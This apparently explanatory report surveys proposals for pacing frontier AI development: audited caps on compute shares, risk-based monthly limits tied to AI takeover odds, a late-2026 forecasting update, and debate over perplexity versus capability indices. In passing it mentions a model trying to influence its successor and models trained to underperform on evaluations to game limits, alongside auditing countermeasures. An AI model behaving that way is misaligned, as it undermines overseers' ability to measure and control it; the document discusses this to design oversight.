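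Larsen and Dean describe how such an account could work. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the hours to a common unit, and classify each job by whether it advances capabilities, even as a side effect. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of a random sample of the projects it had classed as not advancing capabilities. An outside auditor would check the totals and descriptions.

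Dean and Larsen (2026) don't think this basic version would hold up against a company determined to cheat. On the proposal's website, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 15% might really use 21%, which would shorten the delay by at most three months when compute doubles every six months. Under a 5% limit, real use could be 11% and the delay could shrink by almost seven months, so stricter limits need more accurate audits.

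### Limits based on risk

AI Futures would prefer to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's plans for the coming period, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company could then go faster when it had good evidence of safety. Unlike a limit on compute, this would also give companies a reason to choose slower but safer methods, or to stop using a model they had caught trying to influence its successor.

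The 1% monthly limit comes from the group's example of a 1.5-year takeoff, in which careful regulation lowers the chance of AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If the example's three leading companies each carry an independent risk of 1% a month, their combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the rule stretched takeoff to 30 months, the combined risk at the same limit would be about 60%, so the limit would have to fall as takeoff got longer to keep the risk at 40%.

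The group concedes that the approach needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies, and that it rewards low risk now more than research with later benefits. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute shares is harder to misuse this way, because it is the same for every company and violations are easier to prove.

### The November 2026 update

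The model's predictions have since turned out to be too slow. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, this speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

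They kept the model and its ranges of inputs, but discarded every simulated path that didn't match the new estimate.

| Method | Median date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's forecast before the update | Around the end of 2028 |
| Model, keeping only paths with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolation of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
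| Other simple extrapolations | Late 2027 to mid-2028 |

The model's date moves later than February if the paths must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. All the forecasters now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. The update calls its explanations for the model's error highly preliminary.

These results make the August simulations outdated, because those used slower forecasts. A cap that starts in January 2027 would begin one month before the filtered model's median date. That would leave little of the early period, when a fixed share gains most of its time. A faster takeoff would make the age rule more effective.

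In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80%, pointing out that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would also have bought more compute to test their ideas. Counting that compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If the total speed-up is twofold, AI then accounts for a factor of less than about 1.4, and the model would keep slower paths. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under that formula, cutting research compute from 66% to 15% would nearly halve the pace of software progress even if the company lost no labor. Tadepalli therefore favors limits on research compute.

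### Measuring the pace

AI Futures would adjust its compute floors as capabilities changed, which requires a measure of capability that companies can't easily distort. It suggested something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Under his proposal, companies would agree not to pass certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

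In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan calls the underlying quantity, *pretraining loss*, an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

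A regulator who tightened a research cap only when loss improved would have left it unchanged between OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, the two models had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch index, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, that 22-point gain is equivalent to about a 20-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

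Kaplan also reports that recent gains have come more from better algorithms than from larger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. A limit on the size of training runs would not have stopped these gains. A cap on research compute would apply to the search for better algorithms, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

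Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit on perplexity but prefer other limits. They think reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The limit would also leave an overhang of algorithms that companies had discovered but not used.

Their example of gaming is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, though it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but a company could also change its training data or the way it splits text into tokens, and it may be unclear whether such a change is cheating. A company could game the Epoch index by training its models to do badly on the tests. AI Futures thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI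 systems search the company's research records for signs of it.
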